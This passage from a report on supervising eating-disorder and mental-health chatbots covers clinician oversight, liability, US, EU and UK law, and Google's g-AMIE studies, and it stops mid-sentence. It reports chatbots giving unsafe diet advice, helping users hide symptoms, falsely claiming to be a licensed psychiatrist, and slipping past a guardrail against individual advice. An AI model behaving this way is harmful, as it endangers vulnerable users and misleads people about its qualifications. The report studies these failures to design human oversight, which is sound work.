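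Requiring a clinician to oversee the chatbot could leave people with less help than they have now. Someone waiting months for eating-disorder treatment may have no clinician who could supervise a chatbot. If a charity closes its chatbot service because it cannot provide a clinician, that person can still use ChatGPT, but without the charity's oversight.

Polling for the charity Mental Health UK suggests that many people do something like this. Almost a quarter of those who had used chatbots for their mental health cited long waits for National Health Service care, according to LBC, and two-thirds found the chatbots beneficial. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* adds that 66% had used general-purpose chatbots, while 29% had used products made for mental health. It also reports that 11% received harmful information about suicide and 9% said that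 chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These are users' own accounts, so they cannot establish that chatbots caused the harm, but they suggest that the unsupervised alternative also has risks.

Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), in *From Skepticism to Support*, argue that AI tools developed by experts can help people at risk of eating disorders, while general-purpose systems often produce harmful content. Jacobson and Fitzsimmons-Craft have developed or tested such expert-made tools. The ED ESSI trial by Sharp and colleagues gives their argument some independent support, but it tested a scripted chatbot on screened patients, so it provides little evidence about an unsupervised generative chatbot open to anyone.

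BACP thinks the government should address waiting lists by paying for more therapy. That would be better for many patients, but a charity can't make that happen, and its users need help this week.

The waiting-list argument succeeds against requiring every user to have their own clinician. It is much weaker against requiring a clinician to set the chatbot's limits and a qualified person to answer its alerts, because one specialist can set limits for 2,000 users. The charity would have to pay for that specialist and for the people on duty. If it cannot afford them, it can narrow what the chatbot does or shorten its hours before giving up on supervision.

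### What specialist knowledge adds

Suppose the chatbot tells a user to swap crisps for carrot sticks and keep a food diary. A general practitioner might reasonably approve this advice, but an eating-disorder specialist would probably stop it, because the user may never eat crisps again and may treat the diary as a daily test.

A specialist also answers some questions differently than a chatbot does. Savannah Erwin, an expert whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, gave the example of a patient who asks, "Why do I need this many calories?" A chatbot tends to explain, while a clinician may respond to the patient's uncertainty about eating, to avoid arguing logically with the illness. A reviewer who checks only whether the explanation is accurate would miss this fault.

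Eating-disorder professionals see human involvement as a safeguard, but they don't assume that just anyone can provide it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, Maas, Franssen and colleagues (2025) analysed two hour-long focus groups in the Netherlands with 22 participants, 16 with clinical backgrounds and six who worked in AI. Both groups proposed a human in the loop and agreed that AI should support clinical reasoning without replacing it. One clinician said that a chatbot's answer about binge eating or vomiting had to be correct because the wrong tips could hurt someone. Others questioned whether people's decisions are always better or easier to explain than AI's, and one had seen young doctors trust AI too much. Participants also wanted clinicians to be trained in what they can and cannot conclude from a tool's output.

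The focus groups collected opinions, and some participants also co-wrote the paper. The groups did not test whether a specialist catches bad advice that a generalist would approve. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on chatbot replies, although it would be fairly easy.

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Food Noise & False Safety*. They gave three small, freely available language models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) thousands of invented requests about food, and an eating-disorder clinician judged 268 of the replies. Some requests, such as asking what to eat today, contained no sign of an eating disorder. The clinician still judged seven of Llama's 23 replies to these requests unsafe, along with seven of the 22 in which Gemma gave advice, but only one of Qwen's 23. When users disclosed an eating disorder and then asked an ordinary question, however,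 the clinician judged 91% of Qwen's replies unsafe.

The clinician was looking for language that most readers would accept, such as praise for "healthy" foods and advice about restriction, so the results are relevant to the carrot sticks. But this specialist was the only judge and also co-wrote the paper. The specialist also marked every outright refusal as safe, which ignores the harm an abrupt refusal can do. The charity should therefore have a second specialist and former patients check its standards.

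Software cannot yet replace the specialist unless its ratings are also checked. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade chatbot replies to questions from an eating-disorder forum. A clinician with relevant expertise then graded some of the same replies for seven kinds of risk, making 628 judgements. The software's risk rating matched the clinician's in 74% of cases, was lower in 18% and was higher in 7%. For the risk of helping users conceal symptoms, it was lower in 25%. Part of the gap may arise because the software was given the users' questions, while the clinician saw only the replies. With only one clinician, it is also impossible to tell whether the software rated risk too low or the clinician was unusually strict.

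A professional licence does not guarantee specialist judgement. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT read about a person with a restrictive eating disorder. ChatGPT recognised a possible eating disorder in every run when the person's weight was low or average, and in 90% of runs when it was higher. In earlier research with the same description, clinicians recognised one in 47% of cases when the weight was low, 21% when it was average and 16% when it was higher. Veillette, Martinez Serrano and Brochu (2018), in *What's Weight Got to Do With It?*, found a related bias among trainee therapists, who diagnosed anorexia or atypical anorexia more often when a fictional client was underweight. The difference disappeared when a broader eating-disorder diagnosis also counted.

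ChatGPT's results on the written cases do not show that it can supervise the service, because someone asked it directly what was wrong. Wang and colleagues tested three other models with users' own questions and added short profiles of the people asking. All three gave safer replies when the profile included a low body mass index rather than a high one. The difference was about 15 points out of 100 for two models and 25 for the third. A model may recognise an eating disorder in a case description and still give a heavier user risky diet advice.

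The charity should look for a supervisor who has treated people of different body sizes for eating disorders. It can test candidates by asking them to grade twenty chatbot replies, including several that sound sensible but would harm these users.

### The supervising clinician's liability and workload

The prescribing model described by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences makes one person responsible for choosing the chatbot, monitoring it and managing harm. Clinicians may hesitate to accept this responsibility if they cannot see the conversations or change the software, because they would be blamed for harm without having any control over the chatbot.

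The law on the overseer's liability is unsettled, and Grando and Solomonides list clearer accountability and liability among their policy priorities. Some statutes now name a licensed professional, but that doesn't settle every question about blame. In many legal systems, a negligence claim against a clinician depends on whether they owed the patient a duty of care and acted as a reasonable colleague would. A clinician who ignored an alert would be in a difficult position, while one who never had access to the conversations might be safer. This gives clinicians an unfortunate reason to avoid reading the conversations.

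The charity can reduce that incentive with a written agreement. The agreement should state which conversations the clinician will read, which they are not committing to read, how soon they will read them, and who covers evenings and holidays. Before starting, the clinician should ask their insurer whether the policy covers supervising a chatbot, including for users they have never met.

Reviewing conversations can easily take more time than a clinician has. The charity's users average five conversations a week. If an outpatient psychologist had 40 patients using the chatbot and spent three minutes on each conversation, reading them all would take ten hours a week. Spending two minutes on a summary of each patient's week would still take 80 minutes, and the summary could leave out the one sentence that mattered. Jacobson says in the Academy's report that the chatbot's approach to treatment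 also has to match the therapist's. If it doesn't, the psychologist must also spend appointments undoing its advice.

Supporters of lighter supervision sometimes compare chatbots with nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose illness and prescribe medicines. Some American states let them work independently, while others require an agreement with a doctor. The supervising doctor may review some records and be available for difficult cases, but does not normally approve every decision. Supporters argue that a chatbot that has proved reliable at a defined task should likewise need only occasional review.

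The comparison is useful in showing that medicine already accepts supervision without a second person checking everything, and that competence can earn more independence. But a nurse practitioner has passed examinations, holds a licence that a regulator can take away, and answers personally for mistakes. They can also examine the patient and phone the doctor when something feels wrong. A chatbot can be set to refer certain cases to a person, but it may not refer the ones it has misjudged. It also handles far more people, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight, so a good record last month may not reflect how it behaves now.

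A trainee therapist is a closer comparison for the charity's chatbot. Levenson notes that supervisors check the work of many trainee therapists, though this becomes rare after training ends. The chatbot should stay under similar supervision until there is good evidence for relaxing it.

### Dividing the duties at the charity

No single person can do all the work for the charity's 2,000 users. The charity could divide it like this:

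| Duty | Who does it | Who covers | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | A clinical lead who specialises in eating disorders, advised by a panel of former patients | A second specialist | Tighten any rule at once; a looser rule needs a trustee's agreement too |
| Reading | Trained support workers, who pass doubtful cases to the clinical lead | Other trained support workers | Report a possible serious error and ask for an urgent response |
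| Responding | A duty clinician who receives alerts | A second person, who gets the alert if nobody acknowledges it within five minutes | Contact the user, their doctor or the emergency services |
| Stopping the system | Whoever is on duty | The service manager | Switch off the chatbot; restarting it needs the clinical lead and a trustee |

Responding will probably cost the most. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one clinician on duty at all times requires about four and a half full-time posts at 37.5 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. If the charity can pay for only two posts, it could open the chatbot when those clinicians are working and show the phone number of a staffed crisis service at other times.

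The rule deliberately makes the chatbot quicker to stop than to restart. A support worker who sees it recommending fasts at 11 p.m. shouldn't have to find a manager before stopping it. A mistaken shutdown will interrupt some users in the middle of a difficult conversation, so the screen should say why the chatbot has stopped and offer contact with a person. The people who run the service will want it back, so someone else should agree that the fault is fixed before it restarts.

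The developer repairs faults but doesn't decide whether an error was serious. It must also tell the charity about changes before making them. According to Winecoff and Klyman, the National Eating Disorders Association, the American organisation that offered Tessa, did not know that its technology provider had introduced generative AI. The charity also needs its own off switch, so that it can stop the chatbot without waiting for the developer to respond.

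An outside auditor should choose a set of conversations each year, check how staff handled them and report directly to the trustees. The service manager should not be able to dismiss the auditor for a bad report. The user's doctor receives urgent information if the user agreed to this at sign-up or the law otherwise permits it, but the charity should not count that doctor as a supervisor.

The charity needs to record a named person for every duty, because a job title can stay on a chart after its holder has left. If the clinical lead resigns and the second specialist cannot take over, the charity should suspend the chatbot until it appoints a replacement.

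## What the law requires

The imaginary charity has named people to set limits, read conversations, answer alerts and stop the chatbot. Whether the law requires any of this depends mainly on how it classifies the chatbot. The same chatbot may count as a medical device, a form of therapy, a companion, all three or none, and each classification brings different duties. The law of the user's location usually applies, so a British charity with a public website might have to consider Illinois law.

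A useful comparison is an imaginary wellness app that a company sells by subscription to adults who want to sleep better, feel calmer and eat well. Its generative chatbot remembers users from day to day and talks about whatever is on their minds. The company says the app isn't for people who are ill, but some of its users will certainly have eating disorders.

### Is it a medical device?

In American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, calls such software a "general wellness" product and also expects it to be low-risk. An app that suggests a regular bedtime is a wellness product, but the same app sold as a treatment for insomnia is a device. The FDA's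 guidance has long listed treating an eating disorder, such as anorexia, as an example of a claim that falls outside the wellness category.

Explaining how a referral works doesn't make the charity's chatbot a medical device, but helping someone with bulimia through dinner probably does. A notice saying "this is not medical advice" wouldn't change much, because the FDA also looks at how a product works and how its maker promotes it. Wording matters more for the wellness app. "Build a calmer relationship with food" is probably a wellness claim, while "overcome binge eating disorder" is a medical one.

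Many AI companies try to avoid FDA regulation by presenting their products as either general wellness products or decision support for clinicians, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). Neither chatbot here qualifies for the decision-support exemption because they talk to the public, and the exemption covers software that advises health professionals.

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI products for mental health. The agency warned that such software could miss suicidal thoughts or misidentify symptoms, and that users could form unhealthy attachments to it. The committee discussed what clinical evidence manufacturers should have to provide, which products need authorisation, and how to monitor software that changes after release. The committee can only advise the FDA, and eight months later the National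 Law Review article still found no definitive FDA guidance on generative AI.

The FDA has since made at least one relevant decision. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that in late June 2026 a company called UpDoc announced clearance for software that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses, within limits set by each patient's clinician. Manatt describes it as the first cleared product that lets patients interact directly with a large language model. The charity's clinical lead would also set limits in advance, but for 2,000 people she has never examined.

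A regulated product can have elaborate oversight even when nobody reads messages as they arrive. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, Alison Darcy describes how Woebot Health oversaw its chatbot. A paid outside physician chaired a safety committee that included a clinical psychologist and a physician from the company. Another member of staff investigated reports of harm, and the company had to report serious events within 24 hours of learning of them. But the chatbot told users that no human was reading their words in real time. Darcy says that the company detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users. That is encouraging, but the company could detect only what users reported or what its software and reviewers picked up.

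### Is it therapy under state law?

American states license therapists, and some now use that power to restrict AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. They may use AI for administration, such as booking appointments, and for "supplementary support", such as preparing therapy notes, but they remain fully responsible for what it produces. AI may generate a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

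A therapist who read every conversation the next morning would still break the law, because the chatbot would already have talked to the client. It is less clear whether she could legally use the chatbot if she approved each message before it was sent, because the Act permits recommendations that a professional has reviewed but limits AI to support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication.

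The Act's ban on detecting mental states arguably covers software that flags suicidal messages, and the Act has no exception for safety monitoring. An Illinois therapist who used the charity's chatbot to monitor patients between sessions might therefore break the law, even though the flagging is meant to protect those patients.

The Act doesn't apply to public self-help and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. This should cover the charity's explanations of treatment. Support during meals is riskier, because the Act's definition of therapy includes services to "improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Saying plainly "this is not therapy" helps, since the exemption depends partly on how the charity describes the product, but advertising help with bingeing would undermine that statement. The separate exemption for peer support covers people who have lived with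 a condition, so a chatbot that imitates such a person wouldn't qualify.

A disclaimer probably achieves less in Nevada. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies that provide AI from claiming that it can give professional mental health care. It also prohibits them from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it, and the definition of care includes preventing mental illness as well as treating it. The law's self-help exception protects advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care, but it doesn't clearly protect a product that delivers such care under another name. The charity could comply with the first prohibition by labelling its product honestly and still violate the second.

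Nevada's licensed providers may use AI only for administrative support. They must independently check the accuracy of any billing information or session notes it produces. Unlike Illinois, Nevada has no provision for AI-written treatment plans that a therapist approves.

Utah is more permissive. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots whose conversations resemble those with a therapist, if a reasonable person would believe that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the law simply by denying in the terms of service that its product does this. The law does not cover scripted chatbots such as ED ESSI and JEM. It also applies only to systems that work "with limited or no human oversight", so it might not cover a service in which clinicians approved every reply.

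A chatbot within Utah's definition must say that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. None of this requires a clinician. But a supplier accused of offences such as practising without a licence can use a special defence, set out in Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*, if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier:

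- involves licensed therapists in development and review;
- tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards;
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- arranges regular, objective reviews, which may include internal or external audits.

The charity's division of duties would satisfy much of this list. The testing requirement is harder to meet, because tests must ensure the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. Few developers could show that convincingly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a systematic review in which only two trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though more recent studies have begun to do so.

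Utah's privacy rules could also affect the charity's escalation plan. A supplier may give a user's health information to a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent, or to a contractor who needs it to keep the chatbot working. The text doesn't mention alerting a doctor who hasn't requested the information. Before launch, the charity would need legal advice on whether it can send such alerts and whether its outside auditor can read conversations.

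The maximum penalty per violation is $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. In Utah, the fine is up to $2,500.

### States that joined in 2026

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The laws in Colorado, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont are already in force, and Rhode Island's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

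State laws differ in the human involvement they require. Colorado and Maine largely follow Illinois. Tennessee prohibits AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, so truthful labelling may be enough there. Vermont is more open to supervised use. According to Manatt Health, professionals in Vermont may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve any mental health services. These tools include software that counts as a medical device, if a professional prescribes or recommends it.

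Texas has a detailed rule about what reviewing AI's work means, but it applies only to licensed behaviour analysts. They must personally review all AI-assisted treatment materials, verify that the information is accurate and evidence-based, and record in the client's file that they have done so. A charity anywhere could sensibly adopt the record-keeping requirement, because an auditor can at least check for a signature in a file.

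States can also use older laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, under the state's Medical Practice Act. The state alleges that one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. It is seeking a court order without first proving that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt described it.

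None of these laws determines who is liable when supervision fails. Manatt counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none of which had passed by its summer update. One of them, California's AB 2575, would prevent AI companies and deployers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software. This would help the charity's clinical lead and discourage companies from adding a clinician mainly to have someone to blame.

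### Is it a companion chatbot?

A chatbot that offers no therapy may still legally be a companion chatbot. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The wellness app probably qualifies, because it remembers users and chats about their day. The charity has a better argument that its narrower chatbot doesn't qualify, but the test is what the system is capable of, so calling it "an information tool" wouldn't be enough to exempt it.

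California law requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. People injured by a violation can sue. The law doesn't require a human to read conversations or respond to anyone, and software that displays a phone number could satisfy the referral rule.

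The annual count of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company might report 10,000 referrals because many of its users are in danger, because its monitor is sensitive, or because its monitor wrongly flags harmless messages such as song lyrics. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the report doesn't include the number of people the monitor missed.

In September 2026, California added Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that companion chatbot operators will have to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if a child threatens self-harm. They will also need independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social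 Media Laws* (2026), and must tell parents if a child disables safety settings. Unlike the 2025 law, these rules involve people outside the company. But a parent who gets an alert about suicide may still not know that a chatbot has been giving their child dieting advice for months.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers users to crisis services. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that the law also requires operators to remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI. A second New York law, the Safe by Design Act, will require age checks before anyone can use an AI companion. Its AI provisions start on 1 January 2027, according to Manatt.

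Washington State's law, which takes effect on the same day, is the most relevant to eating disorders. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) requires operators of companion chatbots to have reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, "including eating disorders". The response may be "automated or human-mediated", but it must refer the user to an appropriate crisis resource. For minors, operators must also take reasonable measures against several manipulative techniques, including encouraging a minor to withhold information from their parents. This rule is directly relevant to chatbots that help teenagers hide symptoms.

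Washington's definition of a companion chatbot doesn't mention social needs, so it could cover the charity's chatbot more easily than California's could. The user accounts that let the charity's staff spot gradual harm also help the chatbot sustain a relationship across several interactions. The charity shouldn't give up these accounts to avoid the law.

The eating-disorder provision will be hard to apply because nearly all the charity's users mention an eating disorder. A monitor that applied it literally would refer almost all of them to a crisis line, and they would soon learn to ignore the referrals. For someone anxious about a meal, an eating-disorder service is more likely to be an "appropriate" resource than a suicide hotline. The charity would do better to write a protocol that separates ordinary disclosures from reports of fainting, vomiting blood or suicidal thoughts, and have a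 specialist approve it.

### Could Washington, D.C. override the states?

In its March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws broadly and called for lighter federal rules. The framework does not directly address AI in mental health, according to the National Law Review article, but it makes an exception for children. States could still enforce their general child-protection laws, and services minors are likely to use would need features that reduce the risk of self-harm.

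The framework is a request to Congress, so the state laws still apply. In June, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models but not laws on their use. Most of the therapy restrictions would probably stay in force. Nobody had formally introduced the bill when Manatt last updated its tracker.

In April, the Justice Department also supported a court challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Colorado's general law on AI discrimination. A court suspended enforcement, and Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one in May. The challenged law was not about therapy, but the episode suggests that a charity should check the state rules before each launch rather than rely on last year's legal memo.

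### The European Union: Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes some related to health, such as emergency patient triage and decisions about who may receive public healthcare services, but has no entry for mental health apps. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report describes mental health applications as high-risk under the Act, which is too broad.

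A health chatbot is more likely to become high-risk by another route, as a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Under EU device law, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs that approval. The charity's support during meals may need it if it guides treatment. The wellness app probably won't, as long as its maker doesn't claim a medical purpose or design for one.

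If a chatbot is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
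- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The charity would not meet this requirement by assigning a support worker who can see alerts but has to email the developer to stop the chatbot.

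Article 14 does not say how many conversations someone must read, set a deadline for answering an alert, or require a health chatbot's overseer to be a clinician. Its word "reverse" also suits a hospital booking better than a conversation, since the charity cannot take back a calorie target that someone has memorised. Effective oversight of a chatbot therefore has to happen mostly before the reply appears, or soon enough afterwards for a person to call the user.

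The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The charity would therefore have until August 2028 to meet Article 14, but its duties under device law are not delayed. The Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to AI applies whether or not a chatbot is high-risk.

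### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute and no equivalent of Article 14. Its medical device rules, enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, cover software only if it has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disease. The rules have long let makers of many lower-risk devices declare their own products compliant. So even if the charity's chatbot is a device, an outside body may never have examined how people supervise it.

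The NHS clinical safety standards go further, because they require a clinical safety officer to sign the software off. One of them, DCB0129, applies to health software used in England's publicly funded health and care services, although the American Academy of Arts and Sciences says that mental health tools in the United Kingdom must comply with it. Both the maker and the NHS trust have duties if the trust pays for the charity's chatbot, but there may be no duties under these standards if the charity offers it independently. NHS England's consultation on revising the standards has closed, and the existing versions apply until it replaces them.

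### The charity and the wellness app compared

The table applies the main rules to the two imaginary products. These are likely answers, and a regulator could disagree with several of them.

| Rule | The charity's chatbot | The wellness app | What a disclaimer does | Human involvement if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably a device if it supports people through symptoms | Probably not, if it avoids claims about disease | Helps the app if its design and advertising agree; does little for the charity | Depends on what the FDA requires for that product |
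| Illinois | Education is exempt; meal support is at risk | Probably exempt as self-help | Can be decisive if true | A licensed professional must conduct the therapy; reading chats afterwards is not enough |
| Nevada | At risk if programmed to treat or prevent an illness | Lower risk | Answers the ban on claims, but perhaps not the ban on programming | The professional must provide the care |
| Utah | Covered | Covered if users would reasonably expect help with a mental health condition | Weak on its own | None for the basic rules; therapists' involvement for the special defence |
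| California SB 243 | Uncertain | Probably covered | Almost nothing | None; an automatic referral is enough |
| Washington State | Probably covered | Probably covered | Almost nothing | Optional |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if it is a device that needs outside approval | Usually not high-risk | Helps only if it matches the product's real purpose | Trained people with the power to intervene and stop it |

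A disclaimer has more legal effect when a product's status depends on what its provider says it is than when it depends on what the product can do. The charity might therefore change its legal position by adding one sentence, without reducing the danger to its users.

The law also applies unevenly to the two products. The wellness app can escape most clinical rules by not naming illnesses, even though it gives diet advice to people who have them. The charity faces more legal risk because it says openly whom it wants to help, hires a specialist and answers alerts.

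### Do strict rules protect people or drive them elsewhere?

Supporters of strict rules argue that a person with anorexia can't easily tell a well-tested chatbot from one that only sounds like a therapist. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV), argues that platforms were claiming to offer therapy without credentials, oversight or accountability. Licensing law suits this problem because it lets the state act before anyone is hurt. In the Academy's report, Arthur Kleinman argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other health care intervention, including checks for suicide and worsening symptoms. Human therapists need a licence before they see their first patient, so it is hard to see why software should start with fewer conditions.

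The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, warns in its commentary *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada's ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Darcy supports strong safety governance, but she found that when doing it properly is very slow and expensive, companies may feel encouraged to act as if no rules applied to them.

Financial incentives also favour less supervision. A new federal programme for chronic conditions, which includes a behavioural health track, pays $180 to $360 per patient per year, and Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on automation. If a clinician's time costs $90 an hour, the whole payment covers two to four hours a year, with nothing left for the software.

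The worry that people will turn to ChatGPT instead is plausible, particularly in Nevada, where the words "specifically programmed" probably cover a charity's eating-disorder chatbot but not a general-purpose one. But there seems to be no study of what users in Illinois or Nevada did after the bans. Some may have turned to general-purpose chatbots, and others to a friend, a helpline or nobody. This objection to the bans also depends on the banned product being safer than ChatGPT, which its maker should have to show.

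The case for strict rules is strongest against false claims, since users lose almost nothing from a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed psychiatrists. Banning a supervised service is harder to justify because it removes the clinician along with the chatbot and doesn't improve the user's other options. Vermont's rule is a better model for supervised services because it allows them only if a professional is involved. The rule would still need to define "review and approve" for a chatbot that might send thousands of messages a night.

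## Having a clinician check every message

Vermont's requirement to "review and approve" could mean that a clinician approves each message before the user receives it, or that the chatbot replies immediately and a clinician reads everything soon afterwards. Prior approval can stop a bad reply from reaching anyone, but the user has to wait. If the clinician reads the messages afterwards, the user may already have followed the advice by the time the clinician objects.

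### Approval before sending

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's detailed design for clinician approval. It uses g-AMIE, a version of the company's experimental medical chatbot AMIE. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because the system may ask patients about their symptoms but may not give them individual medical advice. Such advice includes a diagnosis and any recommendation tailored to the patient, whether about medicines, tests or lifestyle.

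A consultation works like this:

1. g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, medical history and medicines. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it knows and decides whether to ask more.
2. It makes a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks questions that help to tell them apart.
3. It summarises the patient's account, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
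4. A separate part of the software writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
5. A doctor reads the note, edits anything that seems wrong, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

During the first three steps, another language model checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients often ask directly what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer.

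The doctor sees the note beside the full transcript and so can check for details the software left out. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had no reason to doubt it.

The doctor doesn't have to be online during the conversation. The eating-disorder charity could use a similar system for requests that can wait until the next working day, such as help deciding which treatment to ask a doctor about. Someone who is struggling to finish dinner can't wait that long. The charity would also need to control which questions the chatbot asks, because g-AMIE's guardrail checks for advice and would probably allow "What is the lowest weight you have reached?" A person with anorexia might take that question as a challenge.

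### What the doctors' edits achieved

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors playing the patients typed their answers and went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary-care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human groups followed the same rules as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and draft message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and 19 other doctors graded the work before and after the reviewers' edits.

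| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the conversation | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Graders rated the combined result well after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

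These figures do not show that g-AMIE is a better clinician than the people it was compared with. The task suited software, since doctors are used to giving advice as they go and rarely take a whole history by typing, and those in the study had no training in working this way. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

The reviewing doctors thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. Yet graders judged that the doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits to the human drafts helped more often, improving the diagnoses in 12 cases from early-career doctors and ten from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This may be partly because the human drafts were weaker and left more room for improvement.

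The graders, who were also doctors, judged that in 26 of the 60 g-AMIE cases (43.3%), the doctor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. This happened even though a doctor had approved or rejected every message, as a strict rule would require.

Some of this may be disagreement about style, because many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes. The reviewing doctors had no training in the task, and several said they wanted other ways to contact the patient. Vedadi and colleagues report that the doctors consistently corrected details the software had invented and improved the advice on follow-up. But the study doesn't support assuming that a message is safer simply because a doctor has edited it.

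Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could handle five patients in the time three used to take. The saving is useful, but much smaller than a manager might expect when software conducts the whole conversation with the patient.

Ordinary clinics have seen similar limits with a simpler kind of approval, in which software drafts replies to patients' online messages and a doctor edits and sends them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In trials at working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt their workload was lighter.

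Correcting an AI draft may even take a doctor longer than writing the message from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors. The researchers reached this conclusion by comparing AI drafts with real replies.

A clinic shouldn't plan its staffing as if approving a message takes only a few seconds. A reviewer who works that fast probably isn't checking whether the chatbot asked the right questions or left out a warning.

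### A doctor watching live

Google later tested AMIE with real patients, this time letting the chatbot discuss possible diagnoses with them directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked prompt appointments at a primary-care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with the clinician. The clinician was meant to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

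A doctor watched every conversation as it happened, through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven doctors took turns as supervisor. They kept their cameras and microphones off, and had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

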